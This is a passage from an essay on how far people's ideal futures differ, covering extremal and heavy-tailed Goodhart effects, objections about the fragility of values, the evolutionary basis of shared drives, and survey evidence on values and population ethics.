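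Experience won't reveal the difference either. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief, because the belief leads to wrong predictions. Values don't lead to predictions, so two people whose values agree on all everyday cases can differ completely about unfamiliar ones without any failed prediction to reveal it.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024), a wiki page by Katja Grace and two colleagues, builds on Alexander's picture to argue that people who agree now could want very different things if they had more power. A utilitarian and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty today. If they had much more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient pleasure-producing systems that have no knowledge of the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might regard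 the other's future as a radical loss. The page's only counterargument is that everyone might substantially agree after extensive reflection.

This pair is a poor example because the two people also disagree about whether God exists. If they came to agree about that, they might want much the same future.

Alexander's picture also fits moral theories better than it fits most people. A utilitarian who follows the theory consistently has to accept whatever extreme future it recommends. Someone who cares about pleasure, worship and freedom, and has never tried to derive one from another, might give each of them some of the galaxies. Two such people could want similar futures even though the theories that describe parts of their values recommend very different ones. But anyone whose values simply add up could end up wanting an extreme future without ever having adopted a theory.

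### What a search for the best option does to a correlation

The abstract argument for Carlsmith's first premise comes from extremal Goodhart, the version of Goodhart's law that concerns extreme optimisation. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Two measures may rise and fall together among ordinary options, but this correlation can break down when someone searches a much larger range for the option that scores highest on one measure. As Carlsmith describes it, the option that is best by one person's values would then be no better for the other person, on average, than an option picked at random. A random arrangement of matter is worthless to most people, so the first person's ideal would be worthless to the second.

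Whether the correlation breaks down depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose two people, A and B, each score a million possible futures, and their scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. Jointly normal means that each person's scores, and any weighted sum of the two, follow a bell curve. If we measure scores in standard deviations from each person's average, B's expected score for any future is 0.9 times A's score.

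The best of a million draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. A's favourite is therefore worth about 4.38 to B, which is 90 per cent of what B's own favourite is worth. B would usually rank A's favourite among the top few dozen of the million.

Searching through more futures doesn't change this percentage. A and B become less likely to pick the same future, and the gap between 4.86 and 4.38 widens, but both numbers grow by the same proportion, so B still gets 90 per cent. If the correlation were 0.5, B would get 50 per cent. When scores are normally distributed, small differences in values have small effects even under extreme optimisation.

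The result is very different if the scores have heavy tails, which make extreme values much more common than under a bell curve. In one example, each person's score is the sum of a shared part and a private part, and A's private part is independent of B's. The shared part is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.6. Each private part exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x ≥ 1. The private part accounts for a tenth of the variance in each person's scores, so the correlation between A's and B's scores is still 0.9.

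Among a hundred futures, the largest private part is typically about 4 above its average and the largest shared part about 6, so the shared part has more influence and A and B will tend to like the same futures. Among a million futures, the largest private part is about 111 above its average, while the largest shared part is only about 13. A's favourite then almost always has an enormous private part and an ordinary shared part. On average, B gets from it about 0.2 per cent of what B's own favourite would provide, and A gets just as little from B's favourite.

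Heavy tails don't always have this effect, because the shared part can have them too. If the shared part is three times a draw from the same heavy-tailed distribution, the correlation is again 0.9, but each person gets on average about 96 per cent as much value from the other's favourite as from their own. In about 27 cases out of 28, A's favourite ranks first because of the shared part, and B values it nearly as much as A does. In the remaining case, it is almost worthless to B.

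| Shared part | Private parts | What each person gets, on average, from the other's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 90% |
| Normal | Heavy-tailed | 0.2% |
| Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed | 96% |

All three rows have a correlation of 0.9 and a million futures, so we can't tell which row two people are in from how often they agree about ordinary options.

In these percentages, 0 is the value of a random future, whereas on the previous section's scale it is the value of extinction. If the million futures are random arrangements of matter, those two values are about the same. If they are all civilisations of reasonably happy people, someone who got only 0.2 per cent of the possible improvement would still have a future much better than extinction. Carlsmith makes the related point that people who are content with a random universe have little to fear from extremal Goodhart.

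### The theorems on heavy-tailed error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results about when a search for high scores goes wrong. It studies AI training in which developers reward a system with a score U that equals the true value V plus an error X. The same mathematics applies if U is A's score for a future, V is the part of that score that B shares, and X is the part that B doesn't share.

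One of their theorems describes how the average of V changes among options with U above a threshold, as that threshold rises. If X and V are independent, X has a heavy tail, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, this average approaches what it would be for a random option. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

When X has a heavy tail, a very high total most likely comes from a single extreme value. For example, a total of 100 is much more likely to come from an X of about 100 and an ordinary V than from an X and a V of 50 each. So if B learns that A adores a certain future, B can infer a great deal about A's private tastes but almost nothing about whether B would like that future.

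Another of their theorems covers the opposite case. If X has a sufficiently light tail, such as that of a bell curve, and V has no upper limit, then the average of V rises without limit as the threshold rises. However, B's gain can rise without limit and still be a tiny share of what B could have had. If A's and B's scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.01, B's gain from A's favourite would keep growing as the search widened, but on average it would never exceed 1 per cent of B's maximum.

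Both theorems assume that X and V are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is often false in practice. They give an example in which X has a light tail but the search still fails. V is standard normal, and X varies widely when V is between −1 and 1 but is 0 otherwise. In our terms, A has strong private feelings only about futures whose shared part is middling. Nearly all of A's favourites will be futures of this kind, so their shared part can't average more than 1, however many futures A considers. (The limit is 1, rather than the 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because a higher V still helps an option pass the threshold.) If B cares only about the shared part, B's favourite among a million futures would be worth 4.86 to B. A's favourites would give B at most about a fifth of that on average, and the fraction shrinks as the number of futures grows.

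### Which case human values resemble

Nobody seems to have measured the tails of the unshared part of human values. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score an AI's answers, and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. This is relevant to AI training, but we can infer little from it about how much one person would value another's ideal future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's suggestion that a few uses of resources may be far more valuable than the rest doesn't settle the matter either, because they were discussing the total value of a use, and our question is about the part of that value that people don't share. If the best uses are so good because they contain more joy or deeper love than anyone has ever known, most people might value them highly, as in the last row of the table. If each person has their own idea of what makes a use extraordinary,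 the middle row is closer to the truth.

The assumption of independence is probably the least realistic part of these models. Ruth would design her universe rather than choose it from a million random ones. Her matter and energy would be limited, so everything she included would take resources from something else. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. Their aims look compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but making things red and making them cubes both take energy. If the person who wants red things were in charge and didn't care at all about shape, they would use no energy to make cubes.

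Similarly, if memory, friendship and understanding use energy that could produce more bliss, Ruth will leave them out of the minds in her universe, and these are the things Daniel cares about most. She has removed what he values to get more of what she values, so her favourite universe isn't a random one by his standards. This doesn't require heavy tails or bad luck, only that she gives his essential goods no weight and that they use resources she wants for something else.

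### Grace's objection and the best reply

Grace doubts that small differences in values are catastrophic. People would probably have somewhat different values however long they reflected, so "human values" describes a region of possible values, not a single point. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to other people.

This argument compares AI with other people, so it doesn't show that other people's ideal futures are good. Grace acknowledges that you might lose a lot if someone else's values determined the future. But she thinks this isn't obvious, and adds that anyone who believes it has more general problems to worry about than AI.

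Her more direct objection is that each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a value completely, which is a very particular kind of small difference. Grace says one could also call human faces fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. But AI systems that learn from photographs produce convincing faces and hardly ever leave out the nose. A person trying to write down everything humans care about might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose.

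Grace asks what a slight but disastrous difference in values would look like. It is hard to believe that the universe would become worthless because its ruler had a slightly different concept of justice, or valued satisfaction a little more relative to joy. In an earlier post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Grace suggests that somewhat mistaken values might still produce a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one people could have imagined after thousands of years of careful thought.

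Simple mathematics supports her. Suppose A and B both score futures from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, and their scores for any future never differ by more than 0.05. A's ideal future scores 1 for A, so it must score at least 0.95 for B. This holds however many futures A searches and however the scores are distributed. *Formalizing the fragility of values* makes a similar point: if values have a smooth, bowl-shaped mathematical form, changing them slightly moves the best option only slightly. It still predicts that a significant fraction of the approximate values that AI systems might acquire would lead to catastrophe.

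The best reply to Grace is that the mathematical guarantee of 0.95 requires people's scores to be close for every possible future, and we have evidence of closeness only for familiar situations. Two people could give nearly identical scores to every society that has ever existed and still differ by a whole point on a universe of blissful, solitary minds. Their values would look very similar on any test we could give them today, but the guarantee wouldn't apply.

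The analogy with faces has the same limitation. An AI system that produces typical faces imitates examples it has seen. If it instead searched for the image that a face-recognition program scored highest, it might well find a pattern that no human would recognise as a face. Designing an ideal universe is more like that search, since nobody has any examples to imitate.

A person may also be more likely to leave out something that another person values than an AI that has learned human values from examples would be. Grace can reasonably say that such an AI is unlikely to leave out boredom or contact with reality by accident. But Ruth has considered both and concluded, as some of Carlsmith's friends have, that they have no value in themselves. Grace's objection is convincing for people who want the same things in slightly different proportions, as long as each would keep some of everything.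 It doesn't help Daniel, because Ruth would leave out understanding and love, and he thinks nothing else is worth having without them.

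## What a normal human brain fixes about values and what it leaves open

Ruth would leave understanding and love out of her universe, although she was presumably born with much the same curiosity and need for company as Daniel. Whether ordinary people can differ this much depends partly on how far their inborn nature determines what they end up wanting. There is a good evolutionary argument that all normal people share nearly all of their psychological machinery, but it doesn't support the further claim that they must share their ultimate values.

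### Why complex machinery is nearly universal

In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) asked how a universal human nature could exist when nearly every person has a unique set of genes. Their answer concerns complex adaptations, systems of many interdependent parts that evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce. The eye is one example, and the brain mechanisms behind jealousy and cooperation are probably others. Such a system takes hundreds or thousands of genes to build and works only in someone who has all the necessary ones.

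Sexual reproduction makes such combinations hard to preserve. Each child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so children rarely inherit a whole set that worked well together in one parent. Yudkowsky makes the same argument in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), using the example of an adaptation that needs six genes, each independently present in 10 per cent of people. Only 0.1⁶ of the population, or one person in a million, has all six. People with only some of the genes get no benefit from them, so the genes don't spread.

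A mechanism that needs many genes will work in most people only if each gene is extremely common. If it needs a hundred genes and 99 per cent of people have each one, only 37 per cent have the full set. For 90 per cent to have the full set, about 99.9 per cent of people must have each gene.

Yudkowsky infers that complex adaptations must evolve one gene at a time, with each gene becoming nearly universal before others that depend on it can spread. A commenter on his essay objected that a gene could spread even if only 20 per cent of people had the gene it depended on, as long as it did no harm in everyone else. This seems right, but it affects only how a complex adaptation gets started. An adaptation with dozens of essential parts would still fail in most people until nearly everyone had the genes for all of them.

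Some species contain sharply different designs. Tooby and Cosmides point out that a worker ant and a queen have the same genes, though they can look like different species, and that diet determines which of the two a female becomes. Men and women also share nearly all their genes, and a gene on the Y chromosome switches between two programs that everyone carries. Apart from sex and age, Tooby and Cosmides found no evidence of distinct physical types of human, and they expected any purely psychological types to be much subtler.

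They conclude that a normal person is about as unlikely to lack a whole psychological mechanism as to lack a pancreas. If compassion, curiosity and the wish to be liked all depend on mechanisms of this kind, almost everyone has all three. This suggests that people differ mostly in how strongly they feel various drives, which is the best biological reason to expect some common ground between their ideals.

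The conclusion of Yudkowsky's essay is about emotions and brain design, not values. He notes that people in every known culture seem to experience joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. When a commenter guessed that he was preparing to argue for a morality common to all humans, he replied that this wasn't the essay's purpose. The commenter also pointed out that people can be almost identical compared with all possible minds and still vary enormously by human standards.

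### The same machinery with different settings

Suppose everyone has the same complex mechanism for controlling aggression, but people's genes affect how much provocation triggers it. Some people will then have what Tooby and Cosmides call a "shorter fuse". Tooby and Cosmides expect similar differences in almost every feature of the mind, including tastes, talents and levels of activity. They compare the result to a population of identical brains, each with 10,000 microscopic lesions in random places.

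Sexual reproduction doesn't prevent people's drives from varying in strength. A gene that makes people slightly more compassionate can have that effect whatever other genes they have, so it can work without being universal. So the argument that everyone has the same machinery gives us no reason to think that everyone's drives are equally strong.

Tooby and Cosmides think disease explains much of the genetic variation between people. Parasites evolve to exploit their hosts' proteins, so people are better protected if their proteins differ from their neighbours'. They imagine three houses with the same layout, built of wood, brick and stone. The people inside can live the same way, but termites from the wooden house can't eat the other two. Small differences in temperament would mostly be a side effect of this chemical variety.

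People catch diseases from those around them, so this explanation also predicts large genetic differences within communities. Tooby and Cosmides report that about 85 per cent of human genetic variation is among members of the same group, and only about 7 per cent is between what they call races. Ruth and Daniel could have quite differently tuned brains even if their families had lived in the same village for centuries.

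Experience can change the settings too. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that a man who is less attractive than his wife might become jealous more easily because his brain has adjusted to a lasting risk. If so, identical twins in different marriages could develop different temperaments, even though they inherited the same mechanism.

### What twin studies can tell us

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait within a population is due to genetic differences, not how much the trait depends on genes. As Tooby and Cosmides note, genes are responsible for legs, but the number of legs people are born with has a heritability of about zero because almost everyone is born with two. Similarly, the capacity for compassion could have a heritability of zero even if the strength of people's compassion were highly heritable.

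Researchers often estimate heritability by comparing identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary. The simplest method subtracts the fraternal twins' correlation from the identical twins' correlation and doubles the result. If identical twins' scores for compassion correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.30, the estimate is 2 × (0.45 − 0.30), or 30 per cent. This method assumes that both kinds of twin have equally similar environments and that parents aren't genetically alike for the trait. The second assumption is doubtful for politics and religion, because people tend to marry those who share their views. Genetic similarity between parents makes fraternal twins more alike, which lowers the estimate.

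*Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality* reports that twin, family and adoption studies attribute around 30 per cent of the variation in personality to genes. Political attitudes and religiosity are also partly heritable, according to the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter, a popular summary of the field. Identical twins are more alike in these respects than fraternal twins, and adopted children resemble their biological parents more than their adoptive ones.

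Religiosity is closer to a person's ultimate values than talkativeness is. But these studies are about attitudes to existing parties and faiths, and genes could influence those attitudes through general temperament. Someone might go to church because they like ritual and company, without having a settled view of what an ideal future would be.

A heritability of 30 per cent also allows large differences without a genetic cause. If genes and environment simply add up, giving everyone the same genes would reduce the variance to 70 per cent of its present level, and the typical difference between two people to √0.7, or about 84 per cent. Some of the remaining variation would be measurement error, but a world of Ruth's clones would probably still contain a wide range of personalities.

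### Why the differences persist

People differ in how compassionate they are, and one explanation is that new mutations keep appearing. Even if one level of compassion were best for survival and reproduction, these mutations could keep natural selection from making everyone about equally compassionate. Mutations have many chances to alter a trait that depends on thousands of genes, and selection removes slightly harmful variants slowly.

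Another explanation is balancing selection, which preserves several variants because each has an advantage in some circumstances, such as when it is rare. In a standard model, "hawks" fight over a resource worth V, while "doves" back down. The loser of a fight suffers harm C. If C is greater than V, hawks do better than doves only while they make up less than V/C of the population. With V = 1 and C = 4, the population settles at one quarter hawks. Tooby and Cosmides accept that such mixtures may exist, but doubt that they explain much heritable variation, since people could all have the same genes and adopt whichever strategy suits their situation. Nettle (2006) notes that they later allowed that there may be "some thin films" of heritable differences that serve a function.

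In their 2016 review, *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, Penke and Jokela judged that the evidence on most personality traits fits balancing selection. They suggest that people's tendency to seek out or create environments that suit them helps maintain variation in personality. A sociable person and a solitary one may both do well if each finds the right work and friends.

More recent genetic data have made this harder to defend. Del Giudice (2025) reports in *Are heritable individual differences just genetic noise?* that most such traits depend on a very large number of genetic variants. Variants with large effects tend to be rarer and younger, which suggests that selection keeps removing harmful ones, and direct tests for balancing selection have mostly found no evidence of it. Some researchers have concluded that personality differences serve no purpose. Del Giudice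 argues that this goes too far, because the tests are much less informative than people think and many evolutionary histories could produce the same genetic pattern.

The dispute has little direct bearing on Ruth and Daniel. Their case depends on how much their temperaments differ and what their brains do with those differences, not on whether the differences come from old parasites, recent mutations or the advantages of being unusual.

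### How drives become goals

In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes proposes that one part of the brain produces a thought, such as "I'm going to get up", and another part gives it a number, which he calls its valence. If the valence is positive, the thought persists and the person probably gets up. If it is negative, another thought replaces it and the person stays in bed. Similarly, people tend to make plans to bring about futures they find appealing to imagine.

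Innate drives sometimes set a thought's valence directly. When a hungry person starts eating, whatever they are thinking about, usually the food, becomes appealing. At other times the brain guesses the valence from past experience. If opening a social media app has often led to a sign of approval, the idea of opening it becomes appealing. The same happens when a thought keeps leading to another that is appealing or repellent, so its valence can change without any change in the outside world.

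People come to like and dislike general concepts in this way. Byrnes suggests that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts. For example, how you feel about a teddy bear on your bed depends on how you feel about that bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and so on. So the more a plan or possible future involves a concept you like, the better it tends to seem.

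These rules can differ without causing practical disagreement. Byrnes and a friend tend to agree about specific economic policies, although Byrnes has warm feelings about "capitalism" and the friend has strongly negative ones. They also disagree about what counts as capitalism, and the two differences mostly cancel out. But if someone proposed an economy unlike any that has existed, the differences might no longer cancel, and the two friends could want very different things.

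Byrnes emphasises that goals such as reducing suffering, unlike innate drives, are made of learned concepts. For example, people have to learn what a galaxy is before they can have a preference about how to use one.

The genetic argument doesn't apply to ideas, which limits what we can infer from the universality of our machinery. Yudkowsky said as much in reply to another commenter, noting that people can make large jumps in the design of ideas by changing many parts at once. A student can learn a complete moral theory from one book, even though no child can inherit a complex new drive through a single mutation. So people's ideals can leave out something they still have a drive for. Ruth may need company as much as anyone and love her friends, yet conclude that friendship matters only because of how it feels.

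### From two drives to two ideals

Ruth and Daniel's disagreement could have started with a difference in how strongly they felt two ordinary drives. *Social drives 1* distinguishes sympathy, which makes people want their friends to be happy, from the desire for approval, which makes them want their friends to like and admire them. Suppose that Ruth has always felt strong sympathy and cared little about being admired, while Daniel has been the opposite.

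As a child, Ruth can't bear to see anyone cry and is delighted when they cheer up. She comes to find the idea of happy people very appealing, whatever made them happy. Years later she reads that only feelings matter in themselves, which fits nearly everything she already cares about. The theory has consequences that put most people off, such as secretly drugging people to make them happy or forcing them into experience machines. Byrnes thinks that sympathy gives people some motivation to do such things, but that the desire for approval usually outweighs it. Ruth feels little of that desire, so she accepts the consequences.

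Daniel wants the respect of the people he looks up to, such as his grandmother, who taught herself Greek at sixty. He notices that they admire skill, loyalty and persistence, and he would be ashamed if they thought he had tricked a friend into contentment. Byrnes argues that merely imagining approval can be rewarding, which would explain why Daniel enjoys living up to their standards even when nobody is watching. Eventually he values understanding and achievement for their own sake, and he sees nothing that anyone could admire in a universe of passive bliss.

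Other people with the same drives could end up with quite different ideals. If Daniel's heroes had been hedonists, his desire for their respect might have made him a more committed hedonist than Ruth. Sympathy can also lead to different ideals. Thinking about someone else's suffering is unpleasant, so a sympathetic person has a motive to look away, or to decide that the sufferer is unimportant or really doing fine. A woman with Ruth's temperament who learned to do this might care mostly about her family and her garden. So even if we could measure people's drives exactly, we would probably predict their ideals poorly.

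Byrnes's weighted average is over the parts of a thought, not over quantities of resources, so it also doesn't imply that people naturally have linear values. Few people find the thought of a billion happy galaxies a billion times as appealing as the thought of one. Ruth probably needs an explicit principle, such as that twice as many happy minds are twice as good, to want every galaxy filled with the same kind of mind. Without one, she might be content to leave Daniel's friends a few galaxies where they can learn Greek.

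### Why reflection may lead to different places

Further thought may not correct for chance influences on a person's values, such as their temperament or a book they happened to read. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes argues that moral reflection relies on the same process that produced those values. A person imagines a suffering child, or wonders what their friends would think of them, and finds some of these thoughts appealing and others not. When their preferences conflict, they think further, which changes both their beliefs and their desires.

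People also have preferences about their own desires and ways of thinking. A smoker can want a cigarette and dislike wanting it. Someone reflecting on morality may prefer to follow an argument wherever it leads or to trust their gut, and that preference will influence how they settle later questions. Byrnes contrasts this with mathematics, where fixed axioms determine what a person can prove, whatever order they work in. In moral reflection, each new attitude can change the rules for the next step, so the outcome may depend on the path, and some people might cycle through the same views forever.

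A toy model shows how much this could matter. Suppose Ruth gives some weight to general principles and the rest to her reactions to particular cases. Relying on either makes her trust it more, so each round of reflection squares the ratio between the two weights. If she starts with 52 per cent on principles, after six rounds she puts over 99 per cent on them. If she starts with 48 per cent, she puts over 99 per cent on her reactions instead. A conversation that shifted her starting weights by a few percentage points would have decided the result.

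In the same model, people can also become more alike. Someone who starts at 60 per cent and someone who starts at 90 per cent will both end up relying almost entirely on principles. So path dependence alone doesn't show that two people will end up far apart. Whether they do depends on how many stable end points there are and whether the two people start on different sides of a dividing line, and nobody knows either for real moral reflection.

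Byrnes nevertheless guesses that the end points probably differ in important ways across the whole population, not only in unusual cases such as sociopaths. Almost everyone has the same kinds of drive, but Byrnes thinks the relative strengths of drives such as compassion, the desire for approval and the wish for revenge vary substantially. These strengths matter because many moral questions require people to trade one intuition off against another. People's life histories, especially the ideas they encounter, probably add to the differences.

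Simple statistics support the claim that large differences in temperament aren't confined to a few unusual people. Suppose the strength of each drive follows a bell curve, as traits affected by many genes often do. Two people chosen at random will differ by more than two standard deviations on any given drive about 16 per cent of the time. If ten drives are relevant and vary independently, about 82 per cent of pairs will differ by that much on at least one. How much such a difference matters depends on how large a standard deviation is relative to the drive's average strength. If it is a tiny fraction, even people at opposite ends of the curve would feel much the same.

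A moral realist could reply that careful thinkers will converge because they are discovering the same moral truth. Byrnes thinks that if there is a moral truth independent of human drives and culture, there is no obvious reason for careful thinking to lead to it, and it would be a happy coincidence if it did. This is a serious problem for realists who expect convergence, though they might answer that our brains didn't evolve for advanced mathematics either, and mathematicians still agree about proofs. They would then need to explain what guides moral reasoning toward the truth, as the rules of proof do in mathematics.

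### What would count against Byrnes's account

The biology of these social drives is still largely conjectural. Byrnes's 2024 post *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that a single circuit underlies compassion for people we like, spite towards people we hate and the desire for admiration. *Social drives 1* describes the circuit's components as hypothesised groups of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep brain regions that also control hunger. Byrnes suspects that other social drives, including play, love and loneliness, have their own circuits, and cites 2025 work on loneliness by Liu and colleagues.

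If compassion and the desire for approval come from one circuit, people with more of one may tend to have more of the other. Pairs like Ruth and Daniel would then be less common than if the two drives varied independently. But Byrnes distinguishes the drives by whether the other person is thinking about you, and the brain might adjust its response to each situation separately. To find out, researchers would have to identify the neurons involved and measure how their activity varies from person to person. At present, the claim that the drives vary separately relies mostly on everyday impressions of people.

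Byrnes claims more generally that an argument can move people only if it connects with something they already find appealing or repellent. If someone tells you that wearing trousers with an even number of belt loops is important, and can say only that an odd number would be bad, you will have no reason to care. A person who came to care deeply about something unconnected to their earlier likes and dislikes would be a counterexample. Such a case would be hard to confirm, because Byrnes allows for perhaps hundreds of innate drives, and a defender of the claim could usually find a drive that might be responsible.

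The prediction that people will end up with different ideals is easier to test, at least over a human lifetime. Researchers could measure children's compassion and desire for approval, then ask them decades later what future they would choose. If the early measurements did not predict their answers, Byrnes would have overestimated the importance of drives, though people could still differ because of their upbringing and the ideas they had encountered. The prediction would be weakened more if people with very different temperaments and backgrounds kept arriving at the same ideals after long and careful discussion, particularly if they had not talked to each other.

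## How much people's values differ when measured

Psychologists and economists have asked hundreds of thousands of people what they value, usually in their own lives. A few researchers have asked questions closer to Ruth and Daniel's, such as how many people an ideal civilisation would contain, or whether a perfectly pleasant illusion is as good as a real life. People agree fairly well about everyday values but much less about these stranger questions, where their answers also change a good deal with the wording. All the answers concern what people value now.

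### Everyday values in different countries

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed a survey that lists several dozen values, including honesty, social justice, pleasure and wealth. People rate each one as a guiding principle in their life, from −1 (opposed to it) to 7 (supremely important). In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) sorted the values into ten types and compared ratings from 63 countries. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, and samples of about 14,000 schoolteachers and 19,000 students from a wider range of places.

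In the 13 main samples, people gave the highest ratings to benevolence, which covers helpfulness, honesty, forgiveness and loyalty. They rated self-direction (roughly independence of thought and action) and universalism (which includes social justice and equality) next highest, and power lowest. On average, a country's ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the average of the other countries, and the figures for teachers and students were 0.90 and 0.91. The main exceptions were in Africa, where the students' average correlation with the worldwide pattern was only 0.73. On average, people in the black African samples rated conformity highest and gave unusually little weight to self-direction.

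Children seem to acquire this ranking early. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that children aged 7 to 11 already ranked values much as adults do, in a sample of 3,088 from Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand.

Schwartz and Bardi's correlations are between averages, so they don't show that any two individuals agree. Suppose only a fifth of the variation in a person's ratings of the ten types comes from a pattern that everyone shares, and the rest is personal. The ratings of two random people would then have a correlation of 0.2. But if we averaged the ratings of 200 people in each of two countries, the personal parts would mostly cancel out, and the two averages would have a correlation of about 0.98.

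Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, also asked how far individuals within a country share values. They analysed three datasets: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. Values connected with autonomy, competence and relationships were important nearly everywhere, and individuals largely agreed about them. Only conformity varied as one would expect if each culture gave its members a common set of values.

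Economists have found that most variation in people's preferences is within countries. For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018), Falk, Becker and colleagues surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries that contain about 90 per cent of the world's population. They measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and how readily people return favours or take revenge. They chose the questions that had best predicted people's behaviour in earlier experiments with real rewards. For altruism, they asked how willing people were to give to good causes, and how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received the equivalent of 1,000 euros.

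Differences between countries accounted for only 7 to 13.5 per cent of the variation, depending on the trait. For altruism the figure was 12.3 per cent, so the typical difference between two people from the same country is about 94 per cent as large as that between two people from anywhere in the world. Some of the variation within countries is measurement error, since two short questions can't measure anyone's altruism precisely. Falk and colleagues also put every trait on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, so we can't tell from their results whether very altruistic people care about strangers slightly more than others do or a hundred times more.

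### Why agreement about honesty may not help

Ruth and Daniel would probably both rate honesty and kindness highly but, as with medicine, they might agree only about means. Schwartz and Bardi's explanation of the shared ranking suggests that much of the agreement is about means. They think parents and teachers emphasise benevolence because groups fall apart without cooperation. Societies also need people to work and solve problems, and they must allow some self-interest, because people who could never satisfy their own desires would stop contributing. If this is right, people share the ranking largely because human societies need it, so it might have little bearing on a universe of solitary, blissful minds that never have to cooperate.

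Schwartz and Bardi also note little consensus about the importance of pleasure. But people in the survey rated its importance in their own lives, which is a different question from the one Ruth and Daniel disagree about. Ruth might rate pleasure low because she spends her weekends running a soup kitchen. A man who loves good wine might rate it high and still think a universe of pure pleasure would be pointless.

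If large numbers of people cared only about power, or saw no value in other people's welfare, we would expect at least some countries to rank values very differently. The surveys show no sign of this, though a small minority with such values would hardly affect a national average.

### How much happiness makes up for suffering

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) came closer to asking about whole futures. Its nine online experiments tested how a total of 5,776 Americans compare populations with different amounts of happiness and suffering.

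In one experiment, people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love while the rest always felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants wanted about 76 per cent of the inhabitants to be happy before they considered it better for the world to exist than not, which is about three happy people for every unhappy one. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Someone one standard deviation above the average would want about 12.5 happy people for every unhappy one, and someone one standard deviation below it only 1.4.

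Taken literally, these differences could determine whether someone considers a future good or bad. Suppose everyone in some future is ecstatic 90 per cent of the time and in agony the other 10 per cent, and that constant ecstasy would be worth 1. The person who wants a ratio of 1.4 would value this future at 0.76, while the person who wants 12.5 would value it at −0.35 and prefer extinction. But someone who could design a universe would have little reason to include agony, and without it the two people would give the future the same score. Disagreement about this ratio makes people's ideals differ only when one of them wants something that involves suffering. Daniel's universe, where people struggle and sometimes fail, might be an example, although his inhabitants' disappointments are much milder than torture.

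People may also have required so much happiness because they thought torture was more intense than love. To test this, Caviola and colleagues told another 278 people that the happiness and suffering were both mild and equal in intensity. The average requirement fell to about 61 per cent. The most common answer was 51 per cent, and 37 per cent of participants said either 50 or 51, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight. Many others still gave suffering more weight.

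The exact ratios mean much less. In another experiment, 356 people saw a scale on which mild feelings were 1 point from neutral and extreme ones 100 points. Different groups considered different combinations. The last column of the table gives the weight a point of suffering would need, relative to a point of happiness, to explain the average answer.

| Happiness | Suffering | Happy people required, on average | Requirement if every point counts equally | Implied weight of suffering |
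|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | 50% | 2.6 |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Mild | Extreme | 82% | 99% | 0.05 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | 1% | 160 |

No single weight comes close to fitting all four answers. People seem to have wanted most of the population to be happy, then adjusted that share somewhat for how intense the feelings were. This isn't a rule for trading happiness against suffering, and it is a poor guide to what anyone would do with a galaxy.

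People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues asked people when they would push a button to create a new world, instead of when such a world would be good. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people then required, on average, about 100 happy people for every unhappy one. The Center campaigns for more attention to suffering, but Caviola and colleagues also say that people demanded more happiness when the question was about an action. People may feel more responsible for a world they create than for one they judge.

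Another problem is that the researchers asked only what would make a world good overall. The Unjournal commissioned two experts to assess the experiments. According to David Reinstein's summary, one of them, Stijn Bruers, suggests also asking how many people would have to be unhappy to make the world bad overall. If people answered 61 per cent to that as well, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike, and would just be reluctant to call an evenly mixed world good or bad.

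### Whether more people make a future better

Some philosophers hold that making existing people happy is good, but that creating new happy people is neutral. Almost everyone in Ruth's universe would be new, so a person who accepted this view would consider it about as good as an empty one. They would think the same of Daniel's.

Most of Caviola and colleagues' participants don't seem to think this way. When 157 people imagined adding one blissful person to a world of a million people with neutral lives, they rated the change at 5.06 on average, on a scale where 4 meant no difference and 7 meant much better. They thought adding one miserable person would make the world worse by about the same amount. In a second experiment with 369 people, participants rated adding a happy person at 5.64 when the world was empty and 4.74 when it already had 10 billion inhabitants.

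Averages like these can hide a minority who think new happy lives are worth nothing. Caviola and colleagues describe a 2019 study by the economist Dean Spears, who asked what was morally relevant to a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75 per cent of participants thought the child's future happiness and suffering were both relevant, but 15 per cent thought only the suffering was. Parents have many other things to consider, so this is indirect evidence about what people would want done with galaxies. Bruers is also only weakly confident that people reject the neutral view, because he expects their answers to depend on which other populations they could choose.

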